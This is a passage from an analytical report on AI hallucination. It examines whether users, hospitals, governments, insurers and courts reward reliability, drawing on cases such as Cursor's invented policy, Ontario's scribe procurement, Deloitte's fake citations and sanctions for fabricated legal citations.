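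If the preference is real, developers could lose customers by making models more honest. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made this argument in response to OpenAI's 2025 account of why models guess. Tangermann reports in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* that Xing thinks users would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing adds that estimating confidence takes extra computing power, which would raise the cost of every answer. Businesses might pay for this when errors are expensive, but most consumers want a confident answer to everything.

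Xing is probably right that users would dislike a 30% refusal rate, but a cautious chatbot wouldn't need one for ordinary questions. If 9% of its answers were wrong and it could identify them perfectly, it would have to decline only 9% of questions. Real models can't identify their wrong answers perfectly, so they would decline more, including some questions they could have answered. A chatbot with web search could look up many of the answers it was unsure of instead of declining.

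Developers could also make chatbots much more cautious without reaching a 30% refusal rate, since the chatbots in the EBU's test of news answers almost never refused a question.

### When users did force a change

Public complaints have sometimes led to fixes. Within days of Google's launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, people were sharing answers that recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza and praised running with scissors as exercise. Google rushed to fix these errors, according to the Taipei Times article. The errors were so absurd that people could recognise them without looking anything up. Google kept the product and most likely its users too, so embarrassment forced the repairs more than a loss of users did. Von Thun objects that such fixes remove individual errors but leave the unreliable technology in place.

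In December 2024, Apple's software for summarising iPhone notifications produced a false headline under the BBC's name, stating that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The BBC could spot the error at once because it knew what it had published, while an iPhone owner would have had to open the original story. The BBC also had a reputation to protect and was large enough to attract attention, which most people harmed by a false answer are not.

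The clearest example of customers leaving comes from Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. In April 2025, some subscribers found that switching computers logged them out. When one asked why, an automated support agent replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The policy did not exist. Subscribers complained on Reddit and other forums, and some announced that they were cancelling, before a Cursor co-founder explained that the answer was wrong and apologised.

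The customers were leaving because they believed the false policy, so this case does not show users noticing a confabulation and turning away. The policy would have cost them money or made the service less convenient, and they could compare experiences in public. The company could recognize the error because it knew its own policies, and it had good reason to expose it because it was losing subscribers. An invented fact about history or medicine would not have given anyone the same reason to act.

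More often, false answers harm someone other than the company that built the model. Axios reports that a technology reporter lost their job in 2026 after publishing quotes that an AI tool had invented.

### A model of the market for reliability

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a market will reward reliability. In the model, two firms sell AI services, and each can offer either a basic AI model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. A reliable firm can buy certification, such as an independent audit, but only some users understand it.

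When one firm is reliable and the other is not, the average user sees the reliable service's advantage as

Δ = λv − ℓ

Here λ is the share of users who understand the certification, v is the value of the extra reliability to a user, and ℓ is the loss from the extra delay. Every user notices the delay, but only those who understand the certification consider the extra reliability when choosing.

Two more quantities determine who buys what. The extra cost of serving each user with the reliable model is c. Users also have preferences unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface, and t measures how strongly these tie them to one firm. The model places the firms at opposite ends of a line and spreads users evenly between them, with t as the cost of choosing a firm at the far end. Once both firms have set their most profitable prices, the reliable firm's share of users is

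(3t + Δ − c) / 6t

Suppose v = 10, ℓ = 2, t = 2 and c = 1. If only a tenth of users understand the certification, Δ is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the reliable firm's share is (6 − 1 − 1)/12, or one third. If half of them understand it, Δ is 3 and the share is two thirds. The model's formulas for prices and profits give the rest of this table, in which the number of users is set to 1:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
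|---|---|---|
| Perceived advantage, Δ | −1 | 3 |
| Reliable firm's price | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Basic firm's price | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Reliable firm's share | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reliable firm's profit, before development and certification | 0.44 | 1.78 |

If both firms sell the basic model, each earns 1. If only 10% of users understand the certification (λ = 0.1), a firm that switched to the reliable model would have to charge less than its rival for a better product, and its profit would fall by more than half even if development cost nothing. At λ = 0.5, switching raises the firm's profit if development and certification together cost less than 0.78. With these numbers, switching can be profitable only if more than 30% of users understand the certification.

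Users who don't understand the certification still benefit from reliability if they happen to choose the better service. After subtracting the delay and the running cost, the reliable model is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 more per user than the basic one. At λ = 0.1, one reliable firm would raise total welfare by about 2.3, before subtracting the cost of development and certification. If development costs 1, for example, society would gain from the reliable model but neither firm would build it, which Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap.

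The result depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- There are only two firms, and they choose their quality once. Users can't learn from experience, and firms can't build a reputation over time.
- Certification is always truthful.
- Users who don't understand it give reliability no weight at all when choosing.
- Everyone uses one of the two services, so nobody can give up on AI and go back to books or ordinary search.

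The last assumption rules out the competition from other sources that the legal scholar Zhang relies on. The assumption that users learn nothing from experience is also too strong, since people do learn something from public scandals and rankings. That assumption fits some subjects much better than others. A programmer soon finds out that a command doesn't work, but a patient may never learn that a chatbot gave the wrong reason for a symptom.

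Zhang and colleagues did not estimate λ from data, and we can't estimate it from the experiments on checking. In one of those experiments, 82 people (41% of participants) visited websites for every question, but someone can look up an answer without being able to interpret an audit of a model.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Simpler, more standardized certification raises λ, so it works through users' choices. A minimum standard removes the basic language model from the market whether or not users understand the difference. That may suit medical advice, but it would also ban fast, cheap tools that are good enough for brainstorming.

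Liability changes firms' costs directly, so it can work even when few users can judge quality. In the example with λ = 0.1, if the basic model's expected legal cost per user exceeded the reliable model's by more than 2, the reliable firm would win over half the market. But someone must detect the harm and trace it to the firm, and Zhang and colleagues warn that too much liability could make models refuse too many questions. They also note that organisations often demand audits before they buy, which few individual users could demand.

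## Organisations as buyers: hospital tools, consultants' reports and insurance

Unlike a lone chatbot user, a hospital or government department can test a product before paying for it, ask its own experts to check the output, and write an audit or a refund into the contract. It also spends enough for a supplier to care if it leaves. Large buyers should therefore be the customers most able to push developers to reduce confabulation, if any customers can.

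### A summary tool inside the patient record

Epic sells hospitals electronic record software that can now summarise a patient's chart. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated this feature across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives their main results for 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

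The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small single claims ("atomic content units") and flagged the hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgments on five more. In the other 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary.

The true rate could be a few points higher or lower, because the detector and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of the claims in the five test summaries. It would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and nearer 15% if they were all misses. The rate also counts every flagged claim equally, so it doesn't show how many of the seven could have harmed a patient.

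The tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes on average. This isn't an omission rate, because charts contain many old and repetitive notes that a good summary would leave out, so Yesil Science is a little unfair to treat it as ignoring 94% of the record. But a doctor reading the summary can't tell whether one of the unused notes recorded something important. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals.

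Almost all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking, and 46.1% used it often. Many had therefore noticed, or at least suspected, that it was unreliable, and some may have used it less as a result. This mild form of user rejection has little effect on Epic if the hospital keeps paying.

The hospital may never have made a separate decision to buy the tool. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) estimates that 70% to 80% of hospital AI deployments are features that come switched on with the record system, and that hospitals use Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month. IdemLabs sells audits of such tools, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. If the estimate is roughly right, most of these deployments never went through a selection process in which accuracy could have counted.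 A hospital can switch off a bad feature, but to leave the vendor it would have to replace its whole record system.

### Which errors doctors catch

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to check each AI draft before signing it. NYU Langone Health, in New York, tested this check on 100 general medicine admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors then reviewed the notes and found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The AI drafts were also more complete, which may have made them look more trustworthy.

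The hospital responded by having the software link every fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from. Checking a claim now takes a click instead of a search through the chart, though the links don't stop the model from making errors. NYU Langone could make the change because its own staff had written the instructions that Epic's tool follows, and few customers have that much control over a product.

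Doctors catch some kinds of error much more reliably than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. A model running on the hospital's own computers drafted 58 of the 117 discharge documents analysed, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

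A doctor who has just examined the child will probably notice an invented symptom more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, which looks like ordinary medical writing. The doctors changed more than 80% of the drafts, but this does not show that they checked carefully, because discrepancies remained in the final records. Reviewers judged none of these to be seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but there were only 58 AI-drafted documents, and a sample that small could contain no serious errors by chance even if they occur in one document out of 20.

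Some hospitals build their own tools. Stanford deployed one for discharge summaries on a single patient care unit in August 2025. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that hallucinations were rare and that doctors rated most summaries as low risk. Most hospitals can't afford to build their own tools, but those that do can fix faults themselves, because the staff who see the errors work for the same organisation as the people who can correct them.

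The others depend partly on doctors to report errors, and those reports become rarer with time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that grew from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users. Doctors gave less feedback once the tool was part of their routine. A vendor tracking complaints could have mistaken the drop for an improvement in the tool.

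### Ontario's medical scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes the medical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved a list of scribes that doctors could buy starting in April 2025. Before approving any, it gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the notes.

The test worked, in the sense that the evaluators found plenty of errors. All 20 of the approved products made at least one kind, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026):

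- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found", when nobody had mentioned either.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

Supply Ontario approved these products anyway because accuracy hardly affected the score. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points (4%), while a bidder's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Neither had a minimum score. A bidder needed 371 points to pass, so one that scored zero for accuracy could lose another 139 points and still pass, while one with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else.

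The real products may have been less accurate than the test suggested. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and only attested that they hadn't edited the notes, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argue that this reliance on vendors' unverified statements is a more important finding than the hallucinations. On the other hand, two recordings are a small sample, and according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), participants in its discussions pointed out that the findings cover only tools in use up to summer 2025.

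More than 5,000 physicians had joined the programme, and nobody had reported harm to a patient, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Doctors may have corrected the notes, or nobody may have traced a later mistake back to a wrong note. The minister responsible for procurement replied to the audit by pointing out that humans are still involved (CP24, 2026), but the software didn't require doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes.

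Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and to look into mandatory confirmation. It refused to give accuracy more weight, saying the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. A minimum score would probably help most. Doubling the weight to 8% would still let a bidder make up for bad notes with a local office, while a minimum would exclude that bidder. A confirmation button would help less if doctors click it without reading, and the emergency department trial shows that even doctors who read and edit a draft can miss most errors of one kind.

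Supply Ontario's experts detected the errors, and it could have refused to pay. It didn't refuse, perhaps because it neither uses the notes nor suffers from mistakes in them. The doctors who use the notes and the patients who suffer from the mistakes had no say in the scoring.

### An advertised error rate that no hospital could check

Vendors know that hospitals care about accuracy. Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, promotes it with a paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, which claims that errors can now be reduced almost to nothing. Hospitals can reward reliability only if they can tell which of these claims are true.

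Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. If that means one summary in 100,000, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the claim was true. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours. AI summaries are therefore partly a credence good even for a hospital, which has doctors who can check them. Showing that the claim was false could take much less work, since a few severe errors in the first thousand summaries would be enough, but the hospital and Pieces would have to agree on what "severe" meant.

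The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this, and the two sides settled in September 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals were using the software, and two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, had been prominent investors in a $25 million funding round a week earlier.

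Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. For five years, it must avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and tell customers about known risks and limitations (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must either define the measure and explain the calculation or hire an independent auditor (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*).

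These terms restrict only the advertising, so Pieces could comply without fixing any of its model's errors. They could still help in the long run, because a hospital that knows how a vendor calculated its error rate can compare it with a rival's. But the terms bind only Pieces, and even if they applied to other vendors, one that advertises no rate would not have to explain how it calculated it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

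Hospitals know that they are using AI, but an organisation that buys a consultant's report may not know that AI helped write it. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and it contained numerous false references.

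The details are in emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five pages, and a journal article that also appears not to exist. It gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title and used it to justify a way of designing the system, although the journalist who raised the matter pointed out that Carney criticises excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

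Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) recounts that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic, noticed them. A journalist from the Australian Financial Review raised them with the department in August. Five days later the same journalist wrote again, and the department learned of a second set of errors, in the report's case citations. Anyone could have identified most of the invented works by looking up their titles, but Rudge knew the literature well enough to be suspicious.

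The employment department had approved AI for analysing computer code, but Deloitte also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. In September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte hadn't told her department this. A buyer who doesn't know where a supplier has used AI can't decide which parts of the work need extra checking.

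Rishniw demanded repayment of the final instalment of the fee, and Deloitte returned A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price. The department kept the recommendations, which both sides considered sound. A critic quoted by RealKM thought nobody could trust recommendations with such a basis. The false references alone don't prove the recommendations wrong, but they make them harder to check because readers can't consult sources that don't exist.

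Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By then its chief risk officer had overseen a full review of the report, and Deloitte had assured the Department of Finance that there was nothing more to disclose. But the employment department had to replace the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

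The refund was small for a firm of Deloitte's size, but the firm also risked losing other government work worth far more. RealKM puts Deloitte's contracts with this one department at almost A$25 million since 2021, about 250 times the refund. By December 2025, the partner responsible was leaving the firm, according to Media Dragon (2025), and officials said they might seek more money. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved supplier and asking other departments about its work. A supplier that breaches the government's code of conduct can lose a contract or be excluded from a tender, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026).

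The penalty therefore fell on an organisation that could fix the fault, at least in its own procedures. Checking whether a book exists costs far less than A$97,587, so Deloitte now has a good reason to do it. The model's developer had no comparable reason to change anything, because Deloitte had sold the report.

The government also planned new contract clauses. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes one that makes consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", and another on being open about its use. Wilson (2026), in *Protecting Your Data When Consultants Use AI*, still called the clauses "forthcoming" in May 2026. The clause on openness might have helped more in this case than the one on responsibility, since Deloitte accepted responsibility once the errors came out but hadn't mentioned the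 AI when it delivered the report.

The worldwide attention to the Deloitte affair gave other consultancies good reason to check their references before publishing, but evidently not all of them did. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported AI hallucinations throughout a prominent report from KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals. The warning again came from outside the firm, this time from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero benefits from alarm about invented citations, but anyone can test its claims by looking the citations up.

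### Insurance that excludes AI

An insurer could, in principle, do the checking that buyers don't. It loses money when a customer's AI causes harm, it can compare many customers, and it can set premiums based on what it learns.

Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. WR Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy, removing cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' approval for AI exclusions in 2025, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

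If an insurance policy excludes claims caused by a model's errors, the loss stays with the operator, or with the victim if the operator can't pay. That gives the operator a reason to check output more carefully. But the exclusion doesn't reward choosing a better model, because it applies however reliable the model is.

### How a premium could reward reliability

Suppose a hospital group produces 100,000 AI summaries a year and can choose between two tools. Each successful claim by a patient costs $250,000, and the insurer adds 30% to expected losses to cover its expenses and profit.

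| | Basic tool | Reliable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100,000 summaries | 4 | 1 |
| Expected losses per year | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Premium | $1,300,000 | $325,000 |

The hospital would save $975,000 a year on insurance by choosing the reliable tool, so it should be willing to pay up to $9.75 more per summary for it. In the market model described earlier, reliability was unprofitable when too few users understood the certification. An insurance premium would avoid this problem because the hospital could compare the tools in dollars, without anyone there having to understand hallucination rates.

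The insurer has to know the first row of the table, which is hard to estimate from a few claims. If it sees four claims in a year, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten, so a hospital with four claims and another with one might be using equally good tools. With 100 claims, the plausible range is proportionally narrower, from 81 to 122, but the developer will probably have replaced the model several times before an insurer collects that many. Car insurers have less of this problem because they have decades of accident data and drivers change slowly.

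Insurers can test a model before covering it instead of waiting for claims. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, examines each system first. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and it also assesses the customer's model first. Its policy pays when a model performs worse than it did at the start. For example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting claims.

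That condition makes the risk easier to price, but it limits cover to deterioration and excludes ordinary error. If a customer's chatbot was wrong 5% of the time when the policy began and its error rate hasn't changed, the customer may have no claim when a wrong answer does damage. Insurers also can't predict losses from test error rates alone, because losses depend on how the tool is used. The same summary tool will cause fewer claims in a hospital that links every fact to its source than in one where doctors sign summaries without checking them.

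Insurers face another problem when many customers use the same model. If an insurer covers 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, and the losses are independent, it can expect to pay about $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If the customers all use the same model and the losses come from a faulty update that harms all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. It may sensibly refuse that risk even if it knows the error rate exactly.

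Premiums also reflect only harm that leads to a claim. If a patient never learns that a wrong drug in a note caused a bad reaction, the insurer pays nothing and the tool looks safe. Insurance could therefore price the risk of invented references or bad refund advice fairly well but still underprice the medical errors that worry people most.

None of these contracts or prices has been shown to make a model confabulate less. The refund moved part of the loss from Australian taxpayers to Deloitte, and the exclusions move losses from insurers to their customers. The closest to a product improvement is NYU Langone's links to the source notes, which came from the hospital's own study rather than from a penalty or an insurance premium.

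## Invented case citations in court and the effect of sanctions

Courts had a strict rule against invented sources long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. A judge can punish a lawyer who didn't check. The rule is well suited to catching confabulated citations, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to.

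The best-known early case was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and when the court asked for copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The ruling included one of the invented decisions as an appendix. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first reproduced that decision in full and added links to the citations inside it.

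The software developer Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. It evidently didn't.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025, after finding little data on the problem. The counts below come from Willison, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's database page, the legal data company Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

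| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Of the 2,184 decisions in October, 1,492 were American, partly because American court records are easier to search.

The database covers decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than briefly and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Many of the 2,184 decisions record only a warning, so the number of sanctions is lower.

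A count of court decisions leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. Lists of published decisions also differ. According to UNC Law Library, at the start of June 2026 Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American decisions, while Lexis had put a warning about suspect citations on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

The count isn't an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million filed since January 2023 in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, and gets about one in 42,000. This comparison makes the problem look very small, because many of those 40 million cases probably never involved an AI-written brief, and nobody checked the citations in most of the rest.

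The number of new decisions may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the apparent decline mostly to better models and tools.

Some or all of this fall could be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 decisions should date from before 2026. But the database held only 712 on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of the older decisions later. At the third quarter's pace, the database would have about 220 decisions from between 1 October and 23 November. The actual count is roughly 100 lower, a gap that late additions on the same scale would more than fill. Courts also often rule months after a filing, so a real fall in late 2026 would partly reflect the models people were using earlier in the year.

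Lee (2026) has counted 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents so far in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, up from the two or three Lee knew of in February 2025. Lee had expected better technology to make the problem minor by now.

### Who files invented citations

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from the database, all involving lawyers, up to early October 2025. They involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, but two were firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the filing in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%.

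Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so these figures don't show that their lawyers make this mistake more often than lawyers at large firms. They may well do so, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief, but to tell, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each group makes.

People representing themselves appear more often than lawyers. In October 2026, they accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%), and lawyers were involved in 587 (39%). In the British collection, 64% of entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers.

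People without lawyers are often the least able to check a citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that many have no subscription to a commercial legal database and don't know AI can invent cases. The US federal courts' records system charges by the page. Canada has a free database, CanLII, which covers all Canadian courts, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect a litigant to run "a simple search". A rule that everyone must verify citations is much harder to follow for an American without a lawyer than for a Canadian without one.

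### From a warning to suspension

Courts usually treat people without lawyers leniently. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a late-January 2026 version of the database, 28 involved people representing themselves. In 16 of those 28, the court only gave a warning, and in three it ordered the person to pay money. But one American judge recommended permanently dismissing a person's claim, which may harm them far more than a fine would.

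Lawyers face a wider range of penalties. A federal court in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to talk to bar associations or law students about the experience. An Israeli court refused to award legal costs to the winning side. By October 2026, according to Vaquill, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. These sums include payments to opponents as well as fines.

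The largest sanction was about $110,000, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky in Oregon. The court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the statements of law they were supposed to support did not correct the filing, and called it a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar attempt in a Delaware case, Leiske v. Kidd, where a lawyer's corrected brief dropped the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

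Three federal appeals courts issued prominent rulings in 2026:

- In Fletcher v. Experian (February), the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.
- In United States v. Farris (April), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The Sixth Circuit warned that tools from trusted legal companies carry the same risk.
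- In Lnu v. Blanche (June), the Ninth Circuit ordered the lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It too suggested that prompt disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty.

Penalties remain uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which an appeals panel criticised a lawyer's errors but declined to impose sanctions. One judge dissented, wanting the same treatment as in other recent AI cases. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer in November 2026 over a submission full of inaccuracies, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

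Invented material can also harm clients, and fining the lawyer does not by itself repair a client's appeal. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony and the state's highest court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court also amended the state's court rules to require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed similar requirements. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring all filers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it.

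For lawyers, Florida's rule mostly restates an existing duty, though it makes a breach easier to prove. It may do more for people without lawyers, who might not otherwise know they have to check their citations. The rule covers both whether a case exists and whether a brief cites it accurately. A lookup is enough to check the first, but checking the second requires reading the case.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

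Lawyers might avoid invented cases by using legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before answering. The best-known test of these tools is a Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. It covered Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

Before the study, LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". That claim could be literally true if every link leads to a real case, even when the answer misdescribes what the case decided. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), companies found it much harder after the study to claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

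The Stanford results are now old, and newer tests mostly cover other systems. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of the default model in ChatGPT's free version, up to GPT-5.1 from late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems that researchers had built, using questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave models an excerpt from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (legal conclusions) the excerpt cited a case to support. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the correct answer was "none of these".

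| Test | Systems | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial tools | Queries with a hallucination | 17% to 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Free ChatGPT models | Citations where the case doesn't exist or has a different name | About 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o, 6.6% for GPT-5.1 |
| Das and colleagues | Eight research systems | Answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim | 8% to 48% |
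| Demir | Six inexpensive models | Questions with no correct holding where the model picked one anyway | 38% to 86% |

The rates count different things, so they can't be ranked. If 6.6% of citations are fake and the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one fake. At 1.2%, the chance is about 12%. Newer models also produced more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

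Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't reliably better, and the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. But their test stops a year before the apparent fall in court decisions, and models have improved greatly since, so their result doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation for that fall.

Results for retrieval systems depend heavily on the model. In the test by Das and colleagues, the worst systems used the small Llama 3.1 8B. The best combined GPT-5 with a simple keyword search and gave a flawed answer 8% of the time on the civil code and 20% on data protection law. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because, for half of the systems, the paper reports more civil code answers that contradict the source than answers that either contradict it or lack support. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, unless the two counts used different reference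 texts.

In Demir's test, models that couldn't find a suitable authority tended to choose the closest one, so a citation can be wrong even when the case is real. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did this least often, at 30%. But it also declined 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with less than 8% for the ordinary language models. An unnecessary "none of these" adds a few minutes to a lawyer's research, while a wrong choice can end up in a filing.

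None of these newer tests shows whether the commercial tools have improved, but the tools still cause problems. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Whether sanctions deter anyone

Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions are reactive and uneven, and that the growing number of cases shows the problem isn't correcting itself. Some judges agree. One in Indiana wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

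A growing count is weak evidence for this, because it combines three quantities:

decisions = filings written with AI × share containing a fake × share of fakes that a court writes about

Sanctions are supposed to make lawyers who use AI less likely to file invented citations, but AI use and the share of invented citations that get caught have probably both grown. According to an interviewee in TechNewsWorld, 79% of lawyers now use AI in some form, while almost none could have used a chatbot before late 2022. Courts and opponents also now know what to look for.

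The database had 207 American decisions involving lawyers from 2025 and 361 from 2026 by early October. The 2026 pace is about 465 a year, or 2.25 times the 2025 total. Suppose AI-assisted filings doubled and courts became 50% more likely to catch a fake. Decisions would then have tripled if the share of filings with a fake had stayed the same, so an increase to only 2.25 times would mean that the share fell by a quarter. But if AI-assisted filings grew by only half and detection stayed the same, the share rose by half. Nobody has measured the rate per filing, so we can't tell from these counts whether lawyers are submitting fakes more or less often.

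The recent fall in decisions is equally ambiguous. Better models could explain it even if no lawyer had heard of a sanction.

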